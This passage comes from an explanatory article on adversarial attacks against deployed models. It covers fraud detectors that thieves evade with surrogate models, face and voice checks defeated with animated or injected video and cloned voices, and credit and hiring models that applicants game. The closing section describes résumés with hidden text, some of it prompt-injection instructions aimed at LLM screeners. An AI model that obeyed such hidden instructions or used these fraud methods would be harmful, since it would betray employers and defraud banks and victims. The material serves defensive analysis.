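The third dataset held 300,000 home-loan applications, and the attacker could change 28 of the 33 features. The assumed prices were $10 for a phone number, $100 for temporarily transferring a car to another owner and $1,000 for a fake diploma. To improve a credit score, the applicant could pay someone with a perfect score to share their credit, which moves the applicant's score halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

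$10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)).

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, as does going from 0.9 to 0.95, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 costs about $23,200.

Average profits on the loans were between $400,000 and $600,000. They are this high because the entire loan is counted as gain, as if the applicant always received the money and never repaid any of it. The figures therefore reflect the size of the loans more than the attack.

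### Defences that follow the money

The safest defence is to ignore every feature that an attacker can change. On the card data, this lowered accuracy from 0.755 to 0.685. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. On the loan data, accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.556, little better than guessing. On the Twitter data, it barely fell, from 0.775 to 0.773, and Kireev and colleagues saw no point in looking for a better defence there.

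Adversarial training was tried on the other two datasets. The uniform version prepares the model for attackers who spend up to the same fixed sum on any payment. The version weighted by gain assumes that a thief will spend up to g − τ, where g is the thief's gain from the payment and τ is the minimum profit the thief will accept. If τ is $50, the training covers changes costing up to $450 on a $500 payment and none on a $40 payment.

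The weighted defence was consistently better than the uniform one at the same level of accuracy against attackers who wanted a profit, but neither was consistently better against attackers with a fixed budget. On the loan data, uniform training barely helped, and in some settings it increased the attacker's profit. Weighted training aimed only at preventing profits above $1 million still reduced the success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy. Both methods require the defender to guess the attacker's prices, and a model trained against a $10 budget did badly when the attacker had $1,000.

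### Queries, linked features and larger thefts

The attacker in these experiments can submit any payment and see its exact score for free. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), which has a co-author at the payments company Worldline, explains why a card thief cannot. The thief has to make a payment with a stolen card for every query, which costs money, and the payment may be blocked. The thief may also learn the result late, because an investigator can block the card after the payment has gone through. Meanwhile, the company running the model retrains it, so what the thief has learned goes out of date.

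In a test at Sony, Cartella and colleagues used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to an unnamed system in daily use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals but automatically accepted only six (13.6%). If each of the other 38 had cost a thief a $20 card, the thief would have lost $760 and needed at least $127 from each success to cover it. Some of the 38 might still have got past a human reviewer, which would lower that figure.

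Kireev and colleagues also chose features that a thief can change independently. But changing the amount or timing of a transfer also changes other features, such as the total sent that day. A thief who splits €10,000 into 24 hourly transfers of €417 makes each one look ordinary, but by the tenth the account has sent €4,170 in a day. As with malware, changing the computed features directly can give a set of values that no real transactions would produce.

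In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such restrictions matter by attacking a neural network trained on a sample of the same card data. An attack that ignored the restrictions produced only invalid records, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. When the researchers repaired the record after every step of the attack, an average of 93.7 payments per run were valid and fooled the model. That average fell to 4.3 when they also froze the features that a thief cannot control.

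The same two steps had the opposite effect on loan applications, raising the number of valid successes from 3.7 to 2,832.3. The loan model relied on facts that borrowers can change, whereas the card model relied mostly on facts outside a thief's control.

The figure of 4.3 probably understates the risk to card payments. Zeng and colleagues let the attack change each number by at most 0.1, which is too little to switch a field from one category to another. The attack therefore could not make the cheap changes to device and email domain that worked well for Kireev and colleagues.

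The last assumption is that the thief wants a fixed amount. Kireev and colleagues dropped it in an extra experiment and found similar profits, but they charged the attacker $1 for every $1 added to the payment, so a larger theft could never earn more. A real thief doesn't bear that cost, because the money is someone else's. Suppose a $200 payment gets through 60% of the time and a $1,000 payment 20% of the time, and each blocked payment costs the thief a $20 card. The smaller payment earns 120 − 8 = $112 on average, while the larger one earns 200 − 16 = $184 even though it fails more often.

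### Transfers by a thief who knows the account

A thief who gets into a customer's online banking, through malware on the customer's computer or a phished password, can read the account's history and use it to estimate the aggregated features. A stolen card does not give the thief that history.

Carminati and colleagues built an attack on fraud detectors for bank transfers. The thief trains a surrogate for the bank's fraud detector, possibly on an old leaked dataset or another bank's data, and collects a month of the victim's transactions, about 18 on average. The thief's program then proposes transfers, discards those that the surrogate flags and sends the rest. The researchers tested the attack on two datasets from a large banking group, with a total of about a million transfers. Between 60% and 100% of the frauds evaded detection, depending on the bank's model.

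Knowing more about the bank's system hardly helped unless the attacker knew everything, so a thief would have little reason to pay for inside information when a rough surrogate does nearly as well. However, the banking group had removed all known frauds from the 2012 to 2015 data, so the researchers added artificial ones modelled on common schemes. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had already shown, on data from one of Italy's largest banks, that a thief could disguise frauds as the customer's normal behaviour.

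#### Choosing whom to rob

A thief with access to many accounts can also look for the ones where fraud is hardest to detect. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) predicted this from a customer's spending. They inserted artificial frauds into customers' purchase histories, recorded how much money a surrogate detector would have missed, and trained a second model to predict that amount for new customers. Accounts with irregular amounts and gaps between purchases tended to score high, presumably because few purchases on them look unusual.

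The data came from an online shopping platform. The table compares robbing random customers with robbing the 100 highest-scoring ones, when the thief has data on 1,921 other customers.

| Kind of fraud | Undetected, random customers | Undetected, chosen customers | Stolen per customer, random | Stolen per customer, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random purchases | 24% | 38% | €215 | €574 |
| Purchases optimised for profit | 87% | 92% | €2,747 | €3,602 |

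Choosing which victims to target raised the amount stolen by 166% for a thief who made random purchases, but by only 31% for one who already used gradients to design each purchase. The paper's abstract gives 54%, which matches neither figure. The euro amounts add up many test frauds on each account, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for estimating how much a thief could steal.

Designing the purchases mattered far more than choosing the victims, at least against the fairly simple detector in this test. The study covered only customers with at least 30 purchases, about 1% of the platform's total. Someone who buys a single stolen card number has no purchase history to analyse, but the platform has every customer's. Doytshman and colleagues suggest that the platform use the scores to decide which accounts need a second login step or a human check.

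### An attacker that learns from blocked cards

Researchers have recently looked for attacks that don't need the victim's transaction history. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) examines gradient attacks that transfer between card-fraud models, but a thief needs suitable data to train a surrogate model. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out that labelled fraud data is very hard to get, and that infecting a customer's device takes much more work than stealing a card. Their attacker starts with no data, makes payments with stolen cards, sees which ones the system blocks, and uses reinforcement learning to shift towards the kinds of payment that succeed.

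Every query in this design is also an attempted theft, so the success rates in the table include all the failures that occurred while the program was learning. The payments are simulated, and "history" means the features computed from past use of the card and the shop's terminal.

| Target model | Thief controls history? | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Yes | 15% | 37% | 75% |
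| Random forest | No | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | Yes | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | No | 80% | 93% | 97% |

In the realistic rows, where the attacker does not control the history, the neural network failed almost at once, while the random forest let the attacker gain very little even after 4,000 frauds. The two models were about equally accurate on ordinary frauds, so a bank that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer the forest.

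A much simpler method, which copied typical values from 1,000 genuine payments, did about as well against the forest. It succeeded 26% of the time from the start. The forest also missed 18% of unaltered frauds.

Suppose each success earns $50 and each blocked attempt loses a $20 card. Raising the success rate from 18% to 24% is then worth 0.06 × $70 = $4.20 per attempt, or $1,260 over the first 300 frauds. Over 4,000 frauds, a rise from 18% to 28% is worth $28,000. These gains would not cover a specialist's fee for a thief with a few hundred cards, but they might for a gang with thousands. Against the neural network, the gain over the first 300 frauds alone would be about $12,800.

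The forest did worse on real payments made by European cardholders in 2013. Even in the hardest setting, the learning attacker's success rate averaged 64% over 4,000 frauds. But the meanings of that dataset's features are not disclosed, so the ones the thief controlled had to be chosen at random. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a thief would do if he could set the amount and the time but not the card's history.

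### What card thieves do instead

Lunghi and colleagues cite research suggesting that most card thieves ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card. That fits the prices above, since learning how the owner shops takes time and a replacement card costs about $20. A thief with many cards can try ordinary purchases until some go through and abandon the cards that are declined.

A fraudster can also persuade the customer to make the transfer, for example by posing as the bank. The payment then comes from the customer's usual device and internet address, with the correct password, so many features look normal without the fraudster having to compute anything. The amount and recipient may still look unusual, but the customer can confirm the payment if the bank asks.

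Loss figures give only a rough idea of whether anyone has found a cheap and reliable way past fraud models. Doytshman and colleagues give worldwide card fraud losses as $27.85 billion in 2017, and Zeng and colleagues cite a figure of $33.41 billion for 2024, a rise of 20% in seven years. The 2024 total was still below the $35.67 billion that forecasters had expected for 2023. Such a method would probably have made losses rise faster. But these totals do not separate frauds by method, and a gang that stole $10 million with computed perturbations would account for only 0.03% of the 2024 figure.

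## Face and voice checks of identity

Banks and government offices check people's faces or voices to try to stop thieves from opening accounts in other people's names or taking over existing ones. Official records describe how criminals have beaten face checks on a large scale. In the two best-known prosecutions, they did so without computing adversarial perturbations.

### A score and a threshold

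*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of a voice check. First, a neural network learns from many people's voices to turn a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar whenever the same person speaks. Each customer then enrols by giving a few samples, and the system stores their embedding. When somebody calls and claims to be that customer, the system computes a new embedding and compares it with the stored one. Face checks do the same with pictures, often using the photo on an identity document instead of an enrolled sample.

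A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the stored embedding e and the new one v:

score = (e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + … + eₙvₙ) / (length of e × length of v).

The system accepts the caller if the score reaches a threshold. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a customer's voice gives (3, 4) at enrollment and (4, 3) on a later call, the score is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A stranger whose voice gives (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.60.

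With many customers, the scores of genuine callers and impostors overlap. A customer with a cold may score lower than a stranger with a similar voice, so every threshold produces some errors. The table uses invented error rates for a bank that receives 100,000 genuine calls and 1,000 from impostors.

| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Customers rejected | Cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% (20) | 0.5% (500) | $42,500 |
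| 0.70 | 0.2% (2) | 2% (2,000) | $14,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.01% (0.1) | 8% (8,000) | $40,200 |

The costs in the last column are based on an assumed loss of $2,000 for each accepted impostor and $5 of staff time for each rejected customer. With these figures, the strictest threshold is nearly as expensive as the loosest. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate.

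The false acceptance rate usually measures how often a system accepts strangers who make no effort to resemble the customer. At a rate of 0.2%, a thief who tried 1,000 stolen identities in an undisguised voice would expect two acceptances. A good imitation, however, may score as high as the customer does. A cloned voice that scores 0.85 would pass at all three thresholds, and raising the threshold to 0.90 to stop it would lock out a large share of real customers.

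### Three ways past the camera

A photo of the right person would pass a face matcher, so most remote checks also test for liveness, meaning that a living person is in front of the camera. In an active test, the person is asked to nod, blink or turn their head. A passive test checks for traces of a screen, a printout or a mask. In *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, Chen, Ma and Ma (2019) call liveness testing the Achilles' heel of the whole process.

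In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a video on a second screen. The camera works normally, so the liveness test may detect the screen's glare or the mask's edge. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a prepared video into the software in place of the camera's picture. There is no screen or mask to detect, and the server must accept or reject what the phone sends. An attacker can also add a computed perturbation to the face, but must still use one of these two routes to get the altered picture to the model.

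A more robust face model helps only against perturbations. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) points out that earlier research concentrated on the models and gave much less attention to the procedure connecting the phone to the server.

### False companies in Shanghai

Chinese businesses use official tax invoices to prove what they have paid, so a false invoice is worth money to somebody who wants to pay less tax. A group in Shanghai set up shell companies to issue false invoices. The person named as a company's owner had to pass a face check to register it on the government's platform.

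In *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业*, a report for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, Lan (2021) gives one suspect's account of the method. The group bought portraits with identity details for 30 yuan (about $4.60) each and used an app to make the faces nod, blink and open their mouths. A modified phone then sent the video to the platform with its camera off. The group also got past the face check in an app for managing electronic business licences, which let it use the licences in the name of a company clerk.

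The platform's face matcher may have worked correctly, because the video showed the person named in the application. The liveness test failed, but an ordinary animation app was enough to defeat it.

Prosecutors named two people, Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018, and valued the invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Two people were imprisoned and fined up to 70,000 yuan ($10,836), Zhu reports in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. The offence of those who defeated the face checks was infringing citizens' personal information, according to Yuan Wei (2021) in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*.

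The research organisation MITRE includes the case in ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems, and says that the pair "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". That is roughly the total written on the invoices, and the sellers would have received only a fraction of it. If clients paid 1% of an invoice's value, for example, the group would have earned 5 million yuan over the whole period.

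That is still far more than the cost of a face check, for which the specialists charged between 25 and 300 yuan. A shell company that issued invoices for 1 million yuan before the tax office closed it would earn 10,000 yuan at the same 1% fee. At the highest price, plus 30 yuan for the portrait, the break-even success rate would be 330/10,000, or 3.3%.

### A man in a wig

Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* says he took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. California had hired a private company, ID.me, to verify claimants' identities.

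ID.me compared a selfie with the photo on an identity document. According to MITRE, Jaklitsch obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen personal details with photos of himself in a wig, then wore the same wig for the selfie. Both pictures showed him, so the face matcher correctly matched them, but the system failed to reject the fake licences.

A man who filed benefit claims in other people's names made little effort to look like them. InsuranceNewsNet's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* quotes an affidavit saying that he presented himself the same way in at least 78 claims, whatever the victim's age or sex. California approved dozens of claims and had debit cards posted to addresses he controlled, and he withdrew the money from cash machines. He sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, or about $18,900 per claim filed,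 including those that failed.

ID.me's investigators identified him and reported him to federal authorities. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison. The sentence also covers a separate fraud that obtained over $1.2 million in pandemic business loans.

Comparing each new selfie with all the earlier ones would have exposed a man who kept returning under different names. But this search needs a far lower error rate than a comparison of two pictures. If the system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, each new claimant would match about ten innocent people among a million earlier ones. Even at one in 10 million, about one honest claimant in ten would match somebody. A shared postal address would help confirm a match.

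An insider can cheat a face check without forging a document or fooling a liveness test. *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system*, from Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission (ICAC), describes a fraud on a building site that used face scans to record attendance. A foreman had somebody replace the stored faces of six workers with the face of one accomplice, who then scanned in for all of them. The wages came to more than HK$250,000. In the formula above, the fraud changed e but not v.

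### What a false face costs

Criminals can buy most of what the Shanghai group used. Xinhua Viewpoint's *一段段逼真的视频竟是伪造的* (2022) reports that in April 2021 police in Hefei broke up a group that turned still photos into videos of moving faces for 2 to 10 yuan each. Other criminals used the videos to register phone cards and payment accounts. A seller in an online chat group offered Lan an altered phone for 1,650 yuan. A buyer who charged 100 yuan per face check and spent 30 yuan on each portrait and set of identity details would recover the price of the phone after 24 jobs.

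Most of the recent Chinese court cases involve small sums:

- A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, about 695 yuan per account, and received four and a half years in prison, according to OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025).
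- China Daily (2025) reports on two men who used bypass software to unlock blocked gaming and social media accounts. One earned 6,000 yuan by renting out the software and reselling personal data, and the other earned 30,000 yuan by reselling faces. They received nine and six months.
- A student in Changsha used AI-generated face videos to reset victims' payment passwords and received one year and ten months, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*. The face alone was not enough, because each reset also required an authentication code.

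These cases involve criminals who were caught, and more careful ones may earn more. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a woman in Beijing who lost 430,000 yuan ($60,680) in June 2021. A caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her savings into a new account. The money was transferred out within minutes, although the transfer was supposed to require a check of her face. Beating that check was only the last step, after the phone call had put the money within reach.

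Official figures are scarcer outside China. Hong Kong's police said in early 2024 that a group had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and had tricked face recognition at least 20 times with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of a person). In November 2024 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially in identity documents, but it gave no total. One of its warning signs is a customer who uses third-party webcam software during a live check, which may mean that the video does not come from the camera.

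MITRE also lists ProKYC, a tool that criminals can buy to make a fake identity document and a matching selfie video, mainly to open accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. The buyer doesn't need to find a real victim. In another entry, testers from iProov, which sells identity checks, passed both active and passive liveness tests on mobile devices by injecting face-swapped video.

### Cloned voices on the telephone

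In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. He made the clone with a commercial service from a few minutes of his speech. The first attempts failed, but after some adjustments the bank's automated line accepted the recording along with his date of birth. The next month, a journalist at Guardian Australia got into his own account with Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, using his customer number and a clone made from four minutes of audio.

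Each test involved one person's own account, so neither establishes a success rate, and a thief would have had to find the recordings and personal details. But the tests required no knowledge of the bank's model. Voice cloning software is designed to reproduce what makes a voice recognisable, which the embedding also measures.

Some banks kept their voice checks. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it was "crazy" that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint for moving large sums. Altman has an interest in the matter, because he co-founded a company that verifies people by scanning their eyes. Kamel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 86 studies, found in a literature search that runs to March 2026. They find that attackers can use cloned voices without access to the model, that these voices routinely fool both machines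 and people, and that most defences react to known attacks and can be bypassed.

The survey also cites three frauds as proof that attacks on voice authentication happen outside the laboratory. In 2019 a British energy executive sent €220,000 to a fraudulent supplier after hearing what sounded like a German chief executive. In 2020 someone posing as a company director obtained about $35 million through a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid $25 million after a video call with imitations of several executives. The criminals deceived people in all three cases, so the frauds show that clones are convincing and profitable, but they do not show whether a bank's software would have accepted the voices.

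A bank can make a voice clone less useful by requiring a second check, such as control of the customer's phone. If a clone passes the voice check 80% of the time, but only one thief in 20 also controls the phone, thieves pass both checks 4% of the time. The voice check then adds very little, since the phone check alone would limit thieves to a 5% success rate.

### Perturbing a voice

A perturbation can make one person's recording pass as another's while it still sounds like the first person. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, state the attacker's problem in terms of the score f, the target's enrolled recording e, the attacker's recording x and the threshold τ. The attacker looks for a perturbation d, no louder than ε, such that

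f(e, x) < τ but f(e, x + d) ≥ τ.

The search uses gradients and stops as soon as the system accepts the recording. To attack several systems at once, it takes gradient steps against each in turn.

Playing the sound aloud makes the attack much less effective, as it does with commands to voice assistants. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the effects of the loudspeaker, the air and the microphone, and used it to compute the perturbation. This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least 33.5% of attacks worked after playback. They also built a detector for such recordings, with an equal error rate of 11.2%. At that setting, a bank with 100,000 genuine calls would wrongly flag 11,200 of them and miss about one attack in nine.

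The main problem for a thief is the e in the formula, because the published attack computes its gradients from a recording of the target speaker. Anyone with such a recording can use it to clone the voice, which takes minutes and requires no model of the bank's system. An attacker could instead estimate the gradient from the system's scores, but a telephone line that returns only yes or no, and may lock the account after a few failures, provides very little information.

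Perturbations could become more valuable if banks installed good detectors of cloned speech. A thief might then clone a customer's voice to pass the voice check and add a perturbation to hide the clone from the detector. Kamel and colleagues treat attacks on these detectors as a separate category.

### Glasses and a hat

The newspaper report on the Shanghai case also describes a computed attack on face recognition. Researchers at the Chinese company RealAI made a pair of patterned glasses from a single photo of the phone's owner. Within 15 minutes, a person wearing them had unlocked 19 models of smartphone, and the method also worked on more than ten financial and government apps. RealAI sells protection against such attacks, but its product manager told Lan that criminals were mainly attacking the liveness test and that the threat from adversarial examples was only beginning to emerge. A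 thief needs the phone itself to unlock it with the glasses, while a video costing 10 yuan might be enough to get into an app.

Some people want to avoid recognition rather than impersonate someone. Komkov and Petiushko designed a printed patch, worn on a hat, that makes a face recogniser fail to identify the wearer. The patch might help someone go unrecognised by a camera that compares faces with a watchlist, but it would not help anyone pass an identity check, where a failed match means rejection.

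Edward Raff and colleagues argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the patch works much less well on recognition models other than the one it was designed for, and that a person or program can remove its effect by cropping out the obvious sticker. They add that anyone who sees the patch can tell the wearer is trying to hide, so it may attract the attention the wearer hoped to avoid.

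Suppose a recogniser normally picks out a wanted person 90% of the time, and the patch lowers that to 40%. If a guard stops half of the people who wear a strange patch, the wanted person gets past both the recogniser and the guard 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time, compared with 10% without the patch. If the guard stops nine in ten, the chance falls to 6%, which is worse than not wearing the patch.

The objection that the patch attracts attention applies only when someone who can act is watching. It does not apply when a computer searches months of recordings for a face, because nobody looks at the frames that do not match. Nor does it apply at an unattended entrance, or in a crowd where many people wear odd hats or printed clothing. It also matters little if the wearer, perhaps a protester, does not mind looking suspicious as long as nobody learns their name. But in most of these situations a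 scarf or surgical mask would also hide much of the face and would look more ordinary. The patch is worth making only where covering the face is forbidden or the recogniser works well on masked faces.

MITRE marks each case in its collection as an incident or an exercise. The Shanghai and ID.me frauds are incidents. In one exercise, MITRE's testers used methods specific to adversarial machine learning to carry out a physical attack on a commercial face identification service.

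### Why one acceptance can pay many times

Fooling an identity check often gives an attacker an account they can use repeatedly, whereas a stolen card may work for only one purchase. The shell companies in Shanghai could issue many invoices, and an approved benefit claim can pay out for weeks.

Suppose each use of an account earns g, and after each use there is a probability q that somebody notices and closes it. The average number of uses is 1/q, so one successful check is worth

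G = g/q.

If each use earns $200 and carries a 5% chance of closure, the account yields 20 payments on average, or $4,000. The hypothetical fraudster introduced earlier spends $2 on each attempt and loses a $10 account with each failure. At the $4,000 return, the break-even success rate falls from 5.7% to 12/4,010, or 0.3%, so the fraudster can profit even if the check stops 99 attempts in 100.

Requiring a new check before every payment would bring G back to $200, provided each check is a fresh test. If the system accepts the same injected video every time, the thief passes every later check at no extra cost. Closing accounts sooner works whatever method the thief used. Raising q from 5% to 25% reduces the value of an acceptance from $4,000 to $800.

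A larger G also makes expensive methods easier to justify. At $200 per success, the fraudster's elaborate method needed about 2,340 attempts to overtake the plain one, but at $4,000 it needs only 123. This holds only if the elaborate method succeeds more often. A thief whose 10-yuan video already passes the check gains nothing from adding a perturbation, however much the account is worth.

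## Automated decisions about loans, job applications and medical bills

People who apply for a loan or a job want a particular decision from the model that assesses them, and they supply much of the information it uses. Most are not criminals, and many of the changes they make to that information are legal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn this can buy books just to improve their child's chances of admission.

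### A threshold that everyone knows

Hardt and colleagues treat the decision as a game with two moves. The institution publishes its classifier f. Each person then changes their features from x to whichever x′ maximises

V × f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, V is what a yes is worth to the person, and c is the cost of the change.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and raising a score costs $20 a point. Anyone within 50 points of the threshold gains by paying to reach it. The lender can anticipate this and raise the threshold by 50 points.

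| Original score | Threshold of 600 | Threshold of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 570 | Pays $600, approved | Rejected |
| 620 | Approved at no cost | Pays $600, approved |
| 660 | Approved at no cost | Approved at no cost |

With the higher threshold, the lender approves the same people it would have approved if nobody had gamed the score. But qualified applicants with scores from 601 to 649 now have to pay to reach the threshold, on average $500 each if the scores are evenly spread. An applicant at exactly 600 breaks even. The lender receives none of this money and may not care that it is wasted.

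The correction works because everyone pays the same price. If some applicants know a trick that costs only $10 a point, no single threshold is right for both them and the applicants who pay full price. Those who know the trick can afford to move 100 points, so someone who starts at 560 can reach 650 for $900. Raising the threshold to 700 would stop that person, but it would also shut out a qualified applicant who starts at 640 and pays full price, since 60 points would cost $1,200.

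Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when costs are separable. A separable cost is the price of the new state minus the price of the old one, or zero if that is negative. For example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 50 books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best classifier is always a threshold when costs are separable. Hardt and colleagues also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on large problems.

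They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, setting the costs to roughly reflect the income a spammer would lose by changing a review. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were wrong.

### Gaming a score and earning it

Two applicants might each spend $600 to raise a score from 570 to 600. The first pays off a credit card and becomes more likely to repay the loan, so the right answer changes along with the score. The second pays a stranger with a perfect record to share it, as applicants could in Kireev and colleagues' home-loan test. Only this second application is an adversarial example, because its score rises although the applicant is no more likely to repay than before.

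The theory above does not account for this difference. Hardt and colleagues judge a classifier by the applicant's original features, so they would count the first applicant's approval as a mistake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) excludes such cases from its model and mentions a student who "games" a test by studying. A lender that raises its threshold to cancel out gaming also penalises people who have really improved. It would do better to base the score on things that applicants can't easily change without becoming safer borrowers.

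### Paying people in Nairobi to look rich

Lending apps in Kenya calculate a credit score from how an applicant uses their phone, and 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan of this kind at the time of a field experiment there. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports the experiment's final results. The researchers put an app on the phones of 1,557 people in and around Nairobi and recorded more than 1,000 features of their calls, texts and app use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what an algorithm inferred about them.

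The experiment had three kinds of week. In control weeks, pay did not depend on phone use. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. In the last stage, it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner", or for matching some other description.

The researchers used the weeks that rewarded a single behaviour to estimate the cost of changing it. They assumed that each further change costs more than the last, so that moving a behaviour from x to x′ costs ½k(x′ − x)². Someone who earns b cents per action will then add b/k actions. The table shows some estimates of k and how many extra actions a week a typical participant would take for one cent each.

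| Behaviour | k | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Someone at the 90th percentile of ability also found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. In the loan example, no single threshold could handle this kind of difference.

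An ordinary algorithm, trained on the control weeks, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because people with high incomes sent fewer. The typical participant would respond by sending 0.395/0.035 ≈ 11 fewer texts, which would raise their payment by 4.5 cents even though their underlying income hadn't changed. The robust rule, which anticipated such responses, deducted only 0.107 cents per text, so the participant would send three fewer texts and earn an extra 0.3 cents. The deduction is about a quarter as large, but the extra payment is less than a tenth as large, because participants cut fewer texts and gain less from each one.

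The next table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the descriptions that the researchers tested.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants knew only the description | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. A lender that switched to the robust rule when it published the formula would see its error rise by only 9.3%. With the formula public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's. The small difference between the rules when the formula was secret could be due to chance, as could the result for the high-income challenge alone.

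Secrecy worked well in the experiment because people guessed badly. When they knew only the description, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could read the formula. But they had only a week at a time and could win at most $10, while a professional could study a lender for months. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out which patterns of phone use led to approval. He then took $30,000 from the lender in a day and disappeared.

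His method was a black-box attack in the sense used here, and it made money. He apparently needed patience and SIM cards rather than gradients. He also cost the lender far more than an ordinary applicant who games a score, since that applicant may still repay. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* makes the same distinction, noting that a lender can often recover money from a borrower approved by mistake, through the courts if necessary, but an attacker may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate.

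Lenders commonly respond to gaming by retraining the model on recent data. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, this led to an endless cycle like the one between Dalvi and colleagues' filter and spammer. The new rules alternated between relying heavily on the behaviour that was easiest to change and ignoring it. Dropping every easily changed behaviour from the model avoids the cycle but discards useful information.

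The experiment is good evidence that a lender can measure the costs of gaming and use them, but it does not show how large the benefit would be in real lending. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the best rule's errors were about as large as the average payment. The model also predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule once it was public, much larger than the $4.64 the researchers observed. Measuring the costs took months of paying people to change their behaviour. A cheaper survey, in which 171 people guessed how Kenyans would respond, gave estimates that correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs.

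### Hidden text in job applications

A job applicant can hide text in an application by making it white on a white page or too small to see. A recruiter who opens the file won't notice it, but software that extracts the text will include it. Applicants used this trick to add keywords such as "Microsoft Excel" long before employers used language models. In the newer version, called prompt injection, the applicant hides instructions for the model on how to rate them.

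The best count of résumés with hidden text comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). About 1% of the 196,682 résumés it examined, all from the recruitment company hireEZ, contained hidden text meant to influence the software. More than 90% of these hidden passages only added content, such as lists of skills or invented experience, and gave no instructions. Most of the applicants who hid text were therefore using Lowd and Meek's "good word" trick. A Duke University summary, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), describes the 1% as containing hidden instructions, but by the study's own figures fewer than about 200 of the résumés did.

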